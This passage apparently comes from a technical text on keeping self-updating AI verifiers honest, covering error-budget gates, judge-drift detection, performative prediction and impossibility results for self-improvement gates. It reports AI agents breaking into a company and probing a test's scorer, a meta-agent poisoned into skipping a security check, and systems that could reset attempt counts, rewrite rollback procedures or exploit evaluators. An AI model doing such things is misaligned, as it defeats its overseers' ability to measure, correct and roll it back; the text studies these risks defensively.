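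Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method, designed for machine-learning competitions where a public leaderboard scores each team's submissions on hidden labels. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a step of 0.02, a score can improve about 50 times at most, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the labels. For k submissions and n labels, the error of the published best score grows at most like ((log k)/n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that publishes every score, it can grow like √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's expression by 1.26 and the other leaderboard's by 10.

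In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the quality of random verdicts, while the Ladder's error stayed about as small as chance alone would produce. But on 1,785 real submissions to a competition, the ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting, and the two methods gave almost the same ranking. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because people are in effect already following the Ladder when they use the hidden labels only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best.

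A gate can work the same way by returning only "adopted" or "rejected" to the update rule. The number of extra labels needed for reuse then has a limit, which follows from a counting argument used by Dwork and colleagues. Suppose the update rule writes 20 candidates in turn, each after receiving the result for the one before. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates, four possible third ones, and so on, or about a million in all. Putting k = 1,000,000 into the formula raises the number of labels for η = 0.02 from 8,400 to about 22,000. That is a large increase, but the guarantee now holds even though the candidates depend on earlier results.

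Iacob and colleagues follow a similar principle. Their meta-agent receives detailed results only from separate training data. The anchor influences the meta-agent only by affecting which workspaces and evaluators the system selects.

### An error budget for updates

A gate that adopts any version with a higher score will adopt many that are no better. The usual protection is a significance test, which limits the chance of adopting a useless update to, say, 5 per cent. But if 20 useless updates each face a separate 5 per cent test, the probability that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

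Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a test that draws on a fixed error budget. The team chooses a total risk δ for the whole life of the system. Attempt number k gets a share αₖ of it, and the gate adopts the update only if the evidence would have at most probability αₖ for an update that is no improvement. The probability of ever adopting such an update is then at most

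α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

One suitable choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)), because these shares add up to δ. With δ = 5 per cent, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent.

In the example with 40 disagreements, suppose the new version is right on 27 and the old one on 13. If the two versions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 27 heads in 40 tosses is 1.9 per cent. The update would pass the gate on the first attempt but not on the second, because later updates need stronger evidence, whatever their quality.

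This test is valid only if the team fixes the number of outputs in advance. Adding labels until the result looks good makes a false success more likely. Wu and colleagues therefore also describe an anytime-valid test, which the team may check at any time. It works like a bet that starts with a stake of 1. With a betting fraction of 0.5, each disagreement that the new version wins multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each one it loses multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/αₖ is at most αₖ. For the first attempt, the gate adopts the update when the stake reaches 40. After 27 wins and 13 losses, the stake is only about 7, so this test needs more labels than the fixed-size test.

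Wu and colleagues compared several gates on a problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. The system being updated was a program for numerical integration, not a verifier. They tested each gate in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

| Gate | Runs that adopted a useless or harmful change (%) | Final success rate (%) | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on eight sampled tasks | 76.5 | 75.8 | 320 |
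| The same, then a 5% test each time | 0 | 77.7 | 2,634 |
| The same, then a test with an error budget | 0 | 77.7 | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 47.2 | 0 |

The second check on fresh evidence accounted for the difference but took almost nine times the resources, and the budget had no visible further effect here. In a further set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a bad adoption from between 3 and 4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. But nearly all the bad adoptions it prevented were of changes with no effect, and performance ended lower because the gate also rejected useful changes. The chance of detecting a modest improvement here was 29 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level but under 5 per cent at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. Any gate working from limited evidence will make some errors, and the budget is designed to guarantee a limit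 on the risk of bad adoptions, even though this means missing some improvements.

In a short run with an image classifier, the second proposed update gained 0.43 points on the data used to select it. On 25,000 fresh draws, it corrected 401 of the old version's errors but introduced 405 new ones, so the confirmation gate rejected it.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designed a coding agent with several controls, including a gate based on this method, but left the gate out of the live tests because it took too long. Sengupta leaves open whether the statistical guarantees still hold when an agent produces the data used in later tests.

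*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) raises the related objection that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of updates assume the data always come from the same distribution. A generator that adapts breaks this assumption, which basic conformal prediction also relies on.

A passed test is also weak evidence about material outside the anchor. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that edits to a rubric can pass a benchmark and still shift a judge's verdicts in other domains.

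### Rolling back an update

Because some bad updates will pass the gate, a team also needs a way to undo them. Restoring the old checklist is easy if the team has stored every version, but undoing the effects of the faulty one is harder. Suppose a reviewer used a faulty checklist for two weeks while its verdicts trained the code-writing model. Restoring the old checklist wouldn't change what the model learned, or any thresholds or pseudo-labels that came from the faulty verdicts. The team would also have to restore the model from the same date and discard the dependent data. It could identify that data with records like those of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which list the evaluators that influenced each score. Wu and colleagues point out that even after a complete rollback, the resources are gone, and so may be the opportunities that a different path would have offered.

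Relying on later updates to undo a bad rule is risky. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with a system whose meta-agent could rewrite both a task agent and its own improvement procedure. Some poisoned benchmark tasks led the meta-agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A benchmark that doesn't test for the fault provides no feedback that would lead the system to remove it.

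### Keeping the scorer out of reach

All these guarantees depend on the system being unable to change how the gate measures success. If an update can alter the scoring code, the easiest way to raise the score may be to make the scoring more lenient. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to focus mainly on how the test's scorer worked.

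In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the meta-agent can edit the evaluators, the task agents and its own instructions, but not the code that scores them and runs the search. Wu and colleagues call for a protected layer that includes the evaluation rule, access to the confirmation data, the statistical test and the record of the error budget. For a self-updating verifier, this means that the update loop may change the criteria but not the anchor or the gate. Changing the anchor or the gate needs separate justification, because passing a test under the old rules doesn't justify replacing those rules.

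The record of past attempts needs the same protection as the labels. With δ = 5 per cent, a system that could reset the count of attempts would have every update tested at the 2.5 per cent level, and after 30 useless updates it would have a 53 per cent chance of having adopted at least one. Pu and colleagues raise the same concern about audit and rollback procedures, because a system that can rewrite them can make its later updates harder to correct.

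## Telling a changed verifier from a changed system

Once a new verifier has passed the gate, it scores by different criteria from the old one. If the average then rises from 70 to 80, the generator may have improved, the verifier may have become more lenient, or both. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, higher scores may reflect a change in what it measures. The Red Queen Gödel Machine avoids mixing two standards by erasing old scores at each checkpoint, but a team that wants to know how much its generator has improved since January needs a comparison that spans checkpoints.

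### Scoring old and new outputs with both verifiers

Gong and colleagues recommend two comparisons. Scoring the same saved versions of a system with different evaluators, under identical test conditions, shows how the evaluator has changed. Scoring successive versions of the system with one fixed evaluator shows how the system has changed. Together they form a two-by-two table. In this invented case, each score is the percentage of outputs that pass:

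| | Old verifier | New verifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator's outputs | 70 | 78 | 8 |
| New generator's outputs | 71 | 80 | 9 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The overall gain is 10 points, from 70 in the top left to 80 in the bottom right. The change in the generator accounts for 1 of those points under the old verifier's criteria and 2 under the new verifier's. The change in the verifier accounts for the remaining 9 or 8, respectively.

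The remaining uncertainty of one point is the interaction, 80 − 78 − 71 + 70 = 1. The generator's changes add two points under the new verifier but only one under the old. The new verifier may detect a real improvement that the old one missed, or the generator may have learned to produce something the new verifier overrates. A team could adopt the convention of splitting the point equally and report 1.5 for the generator and 8.5 for the verifier, but the four scores don't show how it should be divided.

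With 400 outputs from each generator, the difference between the generators' pass rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the two sets are independent, so a gain of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. The comparison between verifiers is more precise because both judge the same outputs. If the new verifier passes 48 of the old generator's outputs that the old verifier rejected, and rejects 16 that the old verifier passed, the pass rate rises by 8 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

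The table still doesn't show whether the new verifier is too lenient or the old one was too strict. Suppose people label both sets of outputs without seeing any scores, and find that 79 per cent of the old outputs are good but only 77 per cent of the new ones. The new verifier's averages are then closer to the truth, but both verifiers report an improvement even though the generator has become slightly worse. The team also has to compare the labels with the verdicts one output at a time, because a verifier can pass the right percentage of outputs and still pass the wrong ones.

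The design also requires the team to keep the outputs that the old verifier rejected, along with that verifier's exact prompt, settings and model. If the team kept only the accepted outputs, the old verifier would pass nearly all of them again, and the new one would look stricter than it is.

Finally, a verifier's update can affect the generator through training, and the table attributes that effect to the generator. To measure it, Gong and colleagues propose running two copies of the loop from the same starting point and freezing one component in one copy. If the verifier is frozen, scoring both generators against the same outside reference after some rounds shows how updating the verifier affected the generator.

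### Adding tests without losing the old ones

A fixed reference makes versions comparable but gradually stops covering the ways the generator fails. Gong and colleagues advise keeping earlier references when adding new tests, and running saved versions of the system on both.

Suppose a generator passed 88 per cent of 200 tests in January. In June the team adds 50 tests for newly discovered faults, and the current generator passes 90 per cent of the old tests and 60 per cent of the new ones. Its score on all 250 is 84 per cent, 4 points lower than in January, even though the generator has improved on both sets of tests. When the team runs the January generator on the new tests, it passes only 40 per cent of them, which brings its score on all 250 to 78 per cent. The January generator already had the faults that the new tests detect.

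### Detecting a judge that changes without notice

A team can draw up a two-by-two table only if it knows when its verifier changed. A verifier that runs on another company's language model may change whenever that company updates the model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a method for teams that monitor a product with such a verifier and need to know whether a drop in scores comes from the product or the verifier.

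Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside 200 human-rated outputs as anchors. With every fifth new output, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. The anchors and their ratings never change, so a lasting shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from a change in the judge.

The method tests for a shift by betting, like the anytime-valid gate described earlier. With y for the judge's score and h for the human rating, both between 0 and 1, it computes

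g = (y − h + 1)/2

and compares this with q, the average of g when monitoring began. Each re-scored anchor multiplies a stake on "the judge has become stricter" by 1 + λ(q − g), where λ is the size of the bet. A second stake bets on a more lenient judge. When the judge rates five qualities, the method keeps ten stakes and raises an alarm if any of them reaches 100. This limits the risk of ever raising a false alarm to 10 per cent.

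If the judge's scores drop by 0.25, g drops by 0.125. With q = 0.5, the largest permitted bet is λ = 2, so a typical anchor multiplies the stake by 1.25, and the stake passes 100 after 21 anchors. With one anchor for every five outputs, that takes about 105 outputs. In Li's simulations on one data set, detecting a drop of this size took a median of 120 outputs.

A separate monitor raises an alarm when the scores of new outputs decline. If the anchor alarm comes first, or at most W outputs after the other alarm, the method attributes the decline to the judge. If the anchor alarm comes later or not at all, the method attributes the decline to the product. A judge that becomes stricter will tend to set off both alarms, so the anchor alarm has to come soon enough for the method to identify the judge as the cause. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, the method wrongly identified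 the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring per 5 outputs, it correctly identified the judge in all 60.

Li also tested two real changes, on a set of assistant answers and a set of summaries. One was a stricter prompt for the same judge model. On the answers, the method returned the verdict "judge" in 91 of 120 runs with W = 50 and in 110 with W = 300. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores further, the figures were 115 and 120. The product had also declined in half of these runs, and Li counts "judge" as the right verdict in those runs too, because a changed judge makes the product's scores unreliable. A team would have to recalibrate the judge before it could find the product's decline.

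The other change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the switch in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries, and it never attributed the change in scores to the product. That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new judge was mostly more lenient and the product monitor reacts only to falling scores.

After the replacement, the average correctness rating of the assistant answers moved by only 0.008, but about 30 per cent of the individual ratings changed. Li's method tracks averages, so it will not detect changes that cancel out. A change confined to one topic is also hard to detect, because the anchors cover all topics together.

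Many teams instead repeat an ordinary 5 per cent significance test after each new observation. On the assistant answers, this gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs where nothing had changed, compared with 3 per cent for the betting method. Li's full setup cost about 64 per cent as much as running the expensive judge on every output, including 20 percentage points for re-scoring the anchors.

An alarm can go off even when an update has improved a self-updating verifier. The method responds to any shift from the starting gap, so it can't distinguish an update that corrects a judge scoring 0.05 too high from one that makes an accurate judge wrong by the same amount. The team would have to recompute q after every deliberate update and use the alarm to detect changes in between.

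### Preferences that form between an agent and its evaluator

The generator can also change by taking on the verifier's preferences, and may then apply them to tasks where they do not help. *EPC* (2026), an anonymous paper, calls this evaluator preference coupling and sets out a protocol for measuring it.

The agent has 11 strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task, and a weight for each strategy. The weights add up to 1 and give the probability of using each strategy. In every round:

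1. The agent draws a strategy and writes a response with it.
2. It writes a second response with a fixed strategy, "step by step".
3. The evaluator picks the better response.
4. The drawn strategy's weight rises by 0.08 if its response wins and falls by 0.04 if it loses. The program keeps every weight at 0.001 or more and rescales them to add up to 1.

The protocol runs 30 rounds on text tasks, 30 on tasks about visual matters, and then each kind again starting from the weights that the other kind produced. If w_B is the set of weights after training on task type B alone, and w_AB is the set after training on A and then B, the coupling coefficient is

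γ = ‖w_AB − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖,

where ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose training on visual tasks alone leaves two strategies with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and training on text first leaves them with 0.9 and 0.1. Then γ is 0.42/0.72, or 0.59. The protocol treats values above 0.5 as substantial and values below 0.2 as weak. The paper lists these results for text followed by visual tasks, from May and June 2026:

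| Evaluator | Runs | Average γ | Runs with γ = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 1.176 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 1.145 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 8 | 1.059 | 0 |
| qwen-plus | 30 | 0.187 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-chat, judging itself | 30 | 0.033 | 97 |

γ probably doesn't measure only the evaluator's preferences. Even if the evaluator decided by coin toss, the drawn strategy would gain an average of 0.02 per round before rescaling, and strategies with more weight are drawn more often. Early luck can then decide which strategy dominates, as in the urn model of police patrols, so two runs can end with different weights even if the evaluator has no preferences. The unequal steps may inflate γ, as the paper acknowledges. With equal steps of 0.06, GPT-4o produced a γ of zero in all 8 runs, but according to the paper, the model may have changed in the meantime.

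The standard prompt always puts the drawn strategy's response first, so an evaluator that tends to pick the first answer would reward every strategy the agent draws. A γ of zero is ambiguous too, because it may also come from an evaluator that can't tell the responses apart.

The paper warns that such measurements go out of date and says that GPT-4o's coupling reversed within four weeks. However, the two results it cites for this come from different models, GPT-4o and qwen-plus. A later measurement of GPT-4o through another access provider gave 0.795 over five runs, but that setup also capped response length.

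The record-keeping rules are more useful than the results. Every measurement has to include the evaluator's version, access route, date, prompt and settings, as well as the tasks and random seeds. A team needs most of this information to rebuild an old verifier for a two-by-two comparison.

### The co-adaptation spiral

Adaptation to a judge can also spread through a whole field. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, by Dietz, describes how this happens with systems that search documents and write answers from them. Researchers first show that a language-model judge ranks existing systems much as people do. Developers then build the same kind of judge into new systems, for example to reorder search results or filter training data. Human assessors often find that this improves the systems. But when researchers use the judge to compare the new systems, part of each score reflects how well the system is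 adapted to the judge. Inferior systems may then score highest and be deployed. Dietz calls this the co-adaptation spiral.

The original human judgments remain correct for the outputs people saw, but the judge's agreement with them no longer shows that it can assess current systems. Dietz adds that a judge can distinguish systems only by qualities it recognises. Once the best systems satisfy everything it checks, it gives them similar scores even if people would see clear differences. This can happen even if the judge and the systems share no components.

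A two-by-two table would not reveal the spiral. If the generator has learned to produce what both verifiers recognise, both will score its new outputs higher, and the higher scores will appear in the table as an improvement in the generator.

Dietz concludes that every evaluation cycle needs fresh human judgments of current systems. Developers can build most other safeguards, such as panels of judges or varied prompts, into the systems themselves, which makes them ineffective as independent checks. She argues that human judgment cannot become a reusable component in the same way. A reward model trained on human labels is reusable, but it can reproduce only existing labels, so it cannot replace fresh judgments. Her position paper reports no new experiment and relies on other studies for the evidence that circular evaluation is unreliable.

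Dietz does not say how long the labelling takes, but it can be roughly estimated. If a verifier agrees with people about 80 per cent of the time, measuring that rate to within 5 points takes about 250 labels. At three minutes each, this is 12.5 hours per cycle, or 50 hours a year for a quarterly check and 650 for a weekly one. Long reports or medical answers would take much longer to label. Dietz also acknowledges that people find it increasingly hard to supply reference material that a language model could not have guessed.

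The usual ways of saving labels work poorly here. Labelling only the outputs on which two verifiers disagree shows which verifier is better but misses the mistakes they share, which are the ones the spiral produces. VeriFine's rule of asking people when progress stalls or two judges disagree has the same gap. Labelling a small random sample every few months would probably reveal more about shared mistakes than frequently labelling disputed cases. Graders revise their criteria as they grade, so the sample should include some outputs from earlier cycles to let the team tell a changed generator from changed graders.

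### Criteria that have ceased to matter

Fresh labels also don't help if the people who supply them apply an outdated standard. Suppose a company wrote its code reviewer's checklist for a website, where speed mattered most, and now uses the code in medical devices, where a crash is far worse than a delay. The reviewer still judges speed correctly. Graders who follow the old guidelines agree with it, the stored tests give the same results, and a two-by-two table shows nothing unusual.

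This is an example of frame lock-in, the failure that Chen and colleagues think a loop can't detect from its own data. Their evidence is thin, which they partly acknowledge by calling it scattered. In simulated physics problems, agents reached the right answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. In repeated rounds of training, a system's behaviour improved while it accumulated no knowledge of methods. Conversations between language models drifted towards similar end states whatever the topic. Agents with records of earlier failed attempts made faster progress, but the records could also keep a capable agent from trying a new approach.

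None of these is a clear case of a loop pursuing an outdated objective. The physics agents had a wrong explanation for a right answer, and the training system lacked memory, which is almost the opposite of holding on to a past view. Chen and colleagues cite the drifting conversations as a different failure, a loss of variety. The records of failed attempts come closest, because past experience narrowed the search, but they show a change in how agents approached a task, not whether the task was still worth doing.

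A-Evolve-Training is an apparent counterexample. This system trained a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human review. It detected that candidates were setting records on its internal measure without improving on an external one, and began to count a high internal score against a candidate. It could make this correction because it had an external target to compare with. The experiment did not test whether the system would detect that the target itself had become outdated.

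Chen and colleagues propose a benchmark that gives systems deliberately outdated objectives and scores them on whether they detect the problem. Their suggested measures include how much evidence a loop needs before it abandons an objective that no longer fits its environment, and whether it drops a line of work while its own score is still rising and is later proved right. They think such a benchmark could be built today, but nobody has built one.

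A team could try the first measure on its own code reviewer by changing the product's requirements on a known date and counting the updates until the checklist reflects the change. The count would depend heavily on the feedback. If the Friday list recorded slow queries but not crashes, the checklist would never reflect a changed requirement about crashes, however many times it was updated.

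## What can be proved about such loops

A count like that describes one loop on one occasion, while a proof covers every loop that meets its assumptions. Real verifiers seldom meet those assumptions exactly. The results below come from statistics, computability theory, logic and decision theory, and most were developed with other systems in mind.

### When repeated updating settles

In performative prediction, a model's predictions change the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the default more likely. A verifier's criteria change the generator's outputs in a similar way.

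Let θ stand for the model's parameters, such as a verifier's threshold, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty the model incurs on data point z. Retraining picks the parameters that would have done best on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θₜ).

Three constants determine whether this settles.

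- **Sensitivity, ε,** limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β,** limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. If the data or the parameters move by d, the slope with respect to θ changes by at most βd.
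- **Strong convexity, γ,** is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A large γ means that the loss has a single, sharply defined minimum.

If the parameters move by d, the data move by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves by at least γ, its minimum shifts by at most (εβ/γ)d. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two settings by at most εβ/γ. If ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. The theorem on self-rewarding models relied on the same kind of contraction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that γ/β is also the exact limit on ε for systems that take only one small training step per round.

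Perdomo and colleagues use a simple case to show that the condition can't be relaxed. In the verifier version of this case, the verifier sets its standard θ to the mean quality of the outputs it sees, and the generator responds so that this mean is 1 + εθ. With the squared loss (z − θ)², where z is an output's quality, the best θ is the mean, and β and γ are both 2. The condition is then ε < 1, and each update is θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ.

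| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 25.96 |
| Limit | 2 | none | none |

A stable standard has to satisfy θ = 1 + εθ, so with ε = 0.5 it is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With ε = 1.2, the standard grows without limit. Real quality can't grow without limit, so either the generator's response would eventually weaken or the rising numbers would be reward inflation.

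Slower updates can stop the standard from overcorrecting, but they can't stabilize a loop that reinforces itself. If the team moves the standard only halfway to the new mean, the factor per round becomes (1 + ε)/2. For ε = 1.2 this is 1.1, so the standard still runs away, though more slowly. If a stricter standard instead makes the generator's outputs worse, with ε = −1.2, full updates swing more and more widely between strict and lenient, while half-updates have a factor of −0.1 and settle almost at once.

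Data from outside the loop can make it converge. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that when the data respond only partly to the model, the contraction factor is multiplied by 1 − α, where α measures how much of the data stays independent of the model. Suppose a quarter of the outputs in the example come from a fixed source with mean quality 1. With ε = 1.2, the update becomes 0.75(1 + 1.2θ) + 0.25 = 1 + 0.9θ, which converges to 10. If half of the outputs come from that source, the update becomes 1 + 0.6θ and converges to 2.5. A modest share of outside data makes this loop converge, but keeping the limit near the source's mean quality takes a larger share.

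If any one of the three conditions fails, some loops never settle. Suppose a generator produces outputs of quality 1 when the standard is below 0.5 and quality 0 when it is 0.5 or higher. The standard then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who changed their financial details to look safer. Retraining settled close to the best model when ε was small but oscillated when ε was large.

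Language models don't satisfy the conditions, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity, but only under a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. A written checklist has no numerical parameters, so a team would first have to choose how to measure the distance between two checklists. Real loops also learn from samples, and for those Perdomo and colleagues require ε < γ/(2β) and guarantee only that the parameters end up within a distance δ of the stable point. The number of examples their proof requires per round grows roughly like 1/(εδ)^m, where m is the number of dimensions of the data. With ten dimensions, halving δ takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

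### Why a stable point need not be the best one

In the example with ε = 0.5, the standard of 2 matches the outputs exactly, so no other standard has a lower loss. In general, a stable model is the best one only for the data it produces, and another model might do better on the data that model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The prediction affects the coin, whose true probability of heads is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the lowest average squared error is at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, we get:

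| | Stable model | Model with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| True chance of heads when X = +1 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Average squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The model with the lowest error gives the less accurate probabilities. Its predictions are too extreme, but they make the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. A verifier could reduce its error in the same way by pushing the generator towards outputs that are easy to judge.

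Retraining can even converge to the worst possible model, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows. The data point is always z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Retraining multiplies θ by 0.8 each round, so from θ = 1 it goes to 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. Once the data have responded, the loss is −0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ², which is lowest at the starting point and highest at 0.

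A team running this loop would measure an improvement at every step. On the data from the first model, moving from θ = 1 to θ = 0.8 lowers the loss from −0.30 to −0.32. Once the data change in response to the new model, the loss rises to −0.19. In this example, the loop converges to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the example, L is 1 and the bound is 1.6, which excludes nothing because every permitted value of θ is within 1 of the stable point. Miller and colleagues point out that the bound is often too loose to be informative. They recommend first estimating how the data respond to the model, then using that estimate to choose the parameters. For a verifier, this would mean trying different criteria on copies of the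 generator and comparing their outputs.

Neither definition requires the standard to be valid, and even the optimal point is optimal only as measured by the loop's own loss. If the product needs outputs of quality 3, the standard of 2 in the first example is too low, even though it is stable and has zero loss.

### A candidate that no gate judges correctly

If updating alone guarantees so little, a team might rely on an automatic gate to adopt only real improvements. A sound gate adopts only improvements, and a complete gate adopts every improvement it is offered. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that no program that always finishes can be both (Theorem 1).

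The theorem holds even for a very simple measure of quality. Suppose one stored output deserves the verdict "accept". A verifier's true score is 1 if it accepts this output, and 0 if it rejects it or runs forever. The current verifier, p, rejects it and so scores 0. Given any gate that always finishes, someone can write a new verifier, q, that judges the stored output as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
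2. If the gate adopts q, reject the stored output.
3. If the gate refuses q, accept the stored output.

To carry out the first step, q needs a copy of its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computer programs, guarantees that such a program exists. Since the gate always finishes, q does too.

| Gate's decision on q | What q does | True score of q | Gate's failure |
|---|---|---|---|
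| Adopts it | Rejects the output | 0, no improvement | Not sound |
| Refuses it | Accepts the output | 1, an improvement | Not complete |

The gate is wrong either way, which completes the proof. The proof uses only the facts that the score depends on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and that some program scores higher than another. It therefore also works for much richer measures of quality.

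Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given nontrivial property. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that is good if rejected and bad if accepted, which they see as the formal counterpart of a generator that exploits its evaluator. They also show that no search procedure can find an improvement every time the proposals contain one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals.

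Randomness doesn't help. If a gate that uses coin tosses decided correctly at least two thirds of the time on every proposal, another program could simulate every sequence of tosses and choose the more probable decision, which would give a perfect gate without randomness. Hiding the gate's code makes q much harder to write, but q still exists, and a generator can gradually learn to predict the gate from its decisions. Returning only "adopted" or "rejected" to the update rule, as the Ladder method suggests, slows this learning but doesn't prevent it.

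The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults people, because a person isn't a program that always finishes. Whether people would do better remains open. The theorem also describes a worst case, in which a gate fails if it misjudges even one of infinitely many possible proposals. It doesn't establish how often a real generator would produce a proposal that the gate misjudges.

### What bounded tests restore and what they miss

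Real gates work within limits, and Moser and colleagues show that limits restore a weaker form of the guarantee. If the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps, considers at most B candidates, and allows a fixed time for generating each one, it can check them all and return one with a higher score whenever there is one. The self-referential candidate no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate to behave as designed. That takes longer than T steps, so the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

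The guarantee covers only the bounded score, meaning success within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raises this score in every round while the true score falls. With six tasks, it looks like this:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
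| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one correct answer and loses another that was too slow to count. A gate that is perfect for the bounded score adopts all three updates, which removes half of the original ability. The series involves no self-reference or attempt to deceive. The earlier 2η bound offers no protection because it assumes that measured and true scores are close, and here they start six tasks apart.

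A test with a longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the usual limit for speed and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. It is still unknown how fast the true score can fall when the generator adapts to the schedule of these checks. Tests can also miss losses unrelated to time. For example, a reviewer that the team tests only on single files could get better at those while losing the ability to find bugs that involve several files.

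### Adopting only what can be proved

The other way to escape the theorem is to give up completeness. A gate that refuses every update is sound but useless. A more practical design adopts an update only if it comes with a proof of improvement that the gate can check. If the proof system is sound, so is the gate, though it will refuse some good updates.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate that adopts only updates it can prove are improvements must miss infinitely many true improvements. A computer could list every update the gate would ever adopt by going through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all true improvements, because it would have to establish that each old verifier never accepts the stored output. Running the verifier is not enough to establish this, since one that is still running after a million steps might accept at the next. If the gate missed only finitely many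 improvements, adding them to its list would produce a complete one, which is impossible.

The Gödel machine is the classic design of this kind. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the resources that computation uses, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success. The searcher generates possible rewrites of the code and tries to prove that running one of them now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. A proven rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the searcher.

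Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search, so the proof must show that the rewrite is better than waiting for anything the searcher might find later. The machine therefore does not simply take the first small gain. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal relative to the axioms, assuming they are consistent. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

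Finding proofs is also extremely slow. The initial searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probability, which falls exponentially with length. In a language with only two instructions, a program of 100 instructions has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If that program needs f steps to write its proof, the search can take about 10³⁰ × f steps. Schmidhuber's guarantee of efficiency treats the factor of 10³⁰ as a constant. He expects the machine to speed up its own searcher, but it would have to find the first proofs with the initial one.

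### Why a verifier can't vouch for its equal

A verifier that replaces itself has to trust its successor's verdicts, including those on outputs that don't exist yet. If both rely on formal proofs, Löb's theorem limits that trust.

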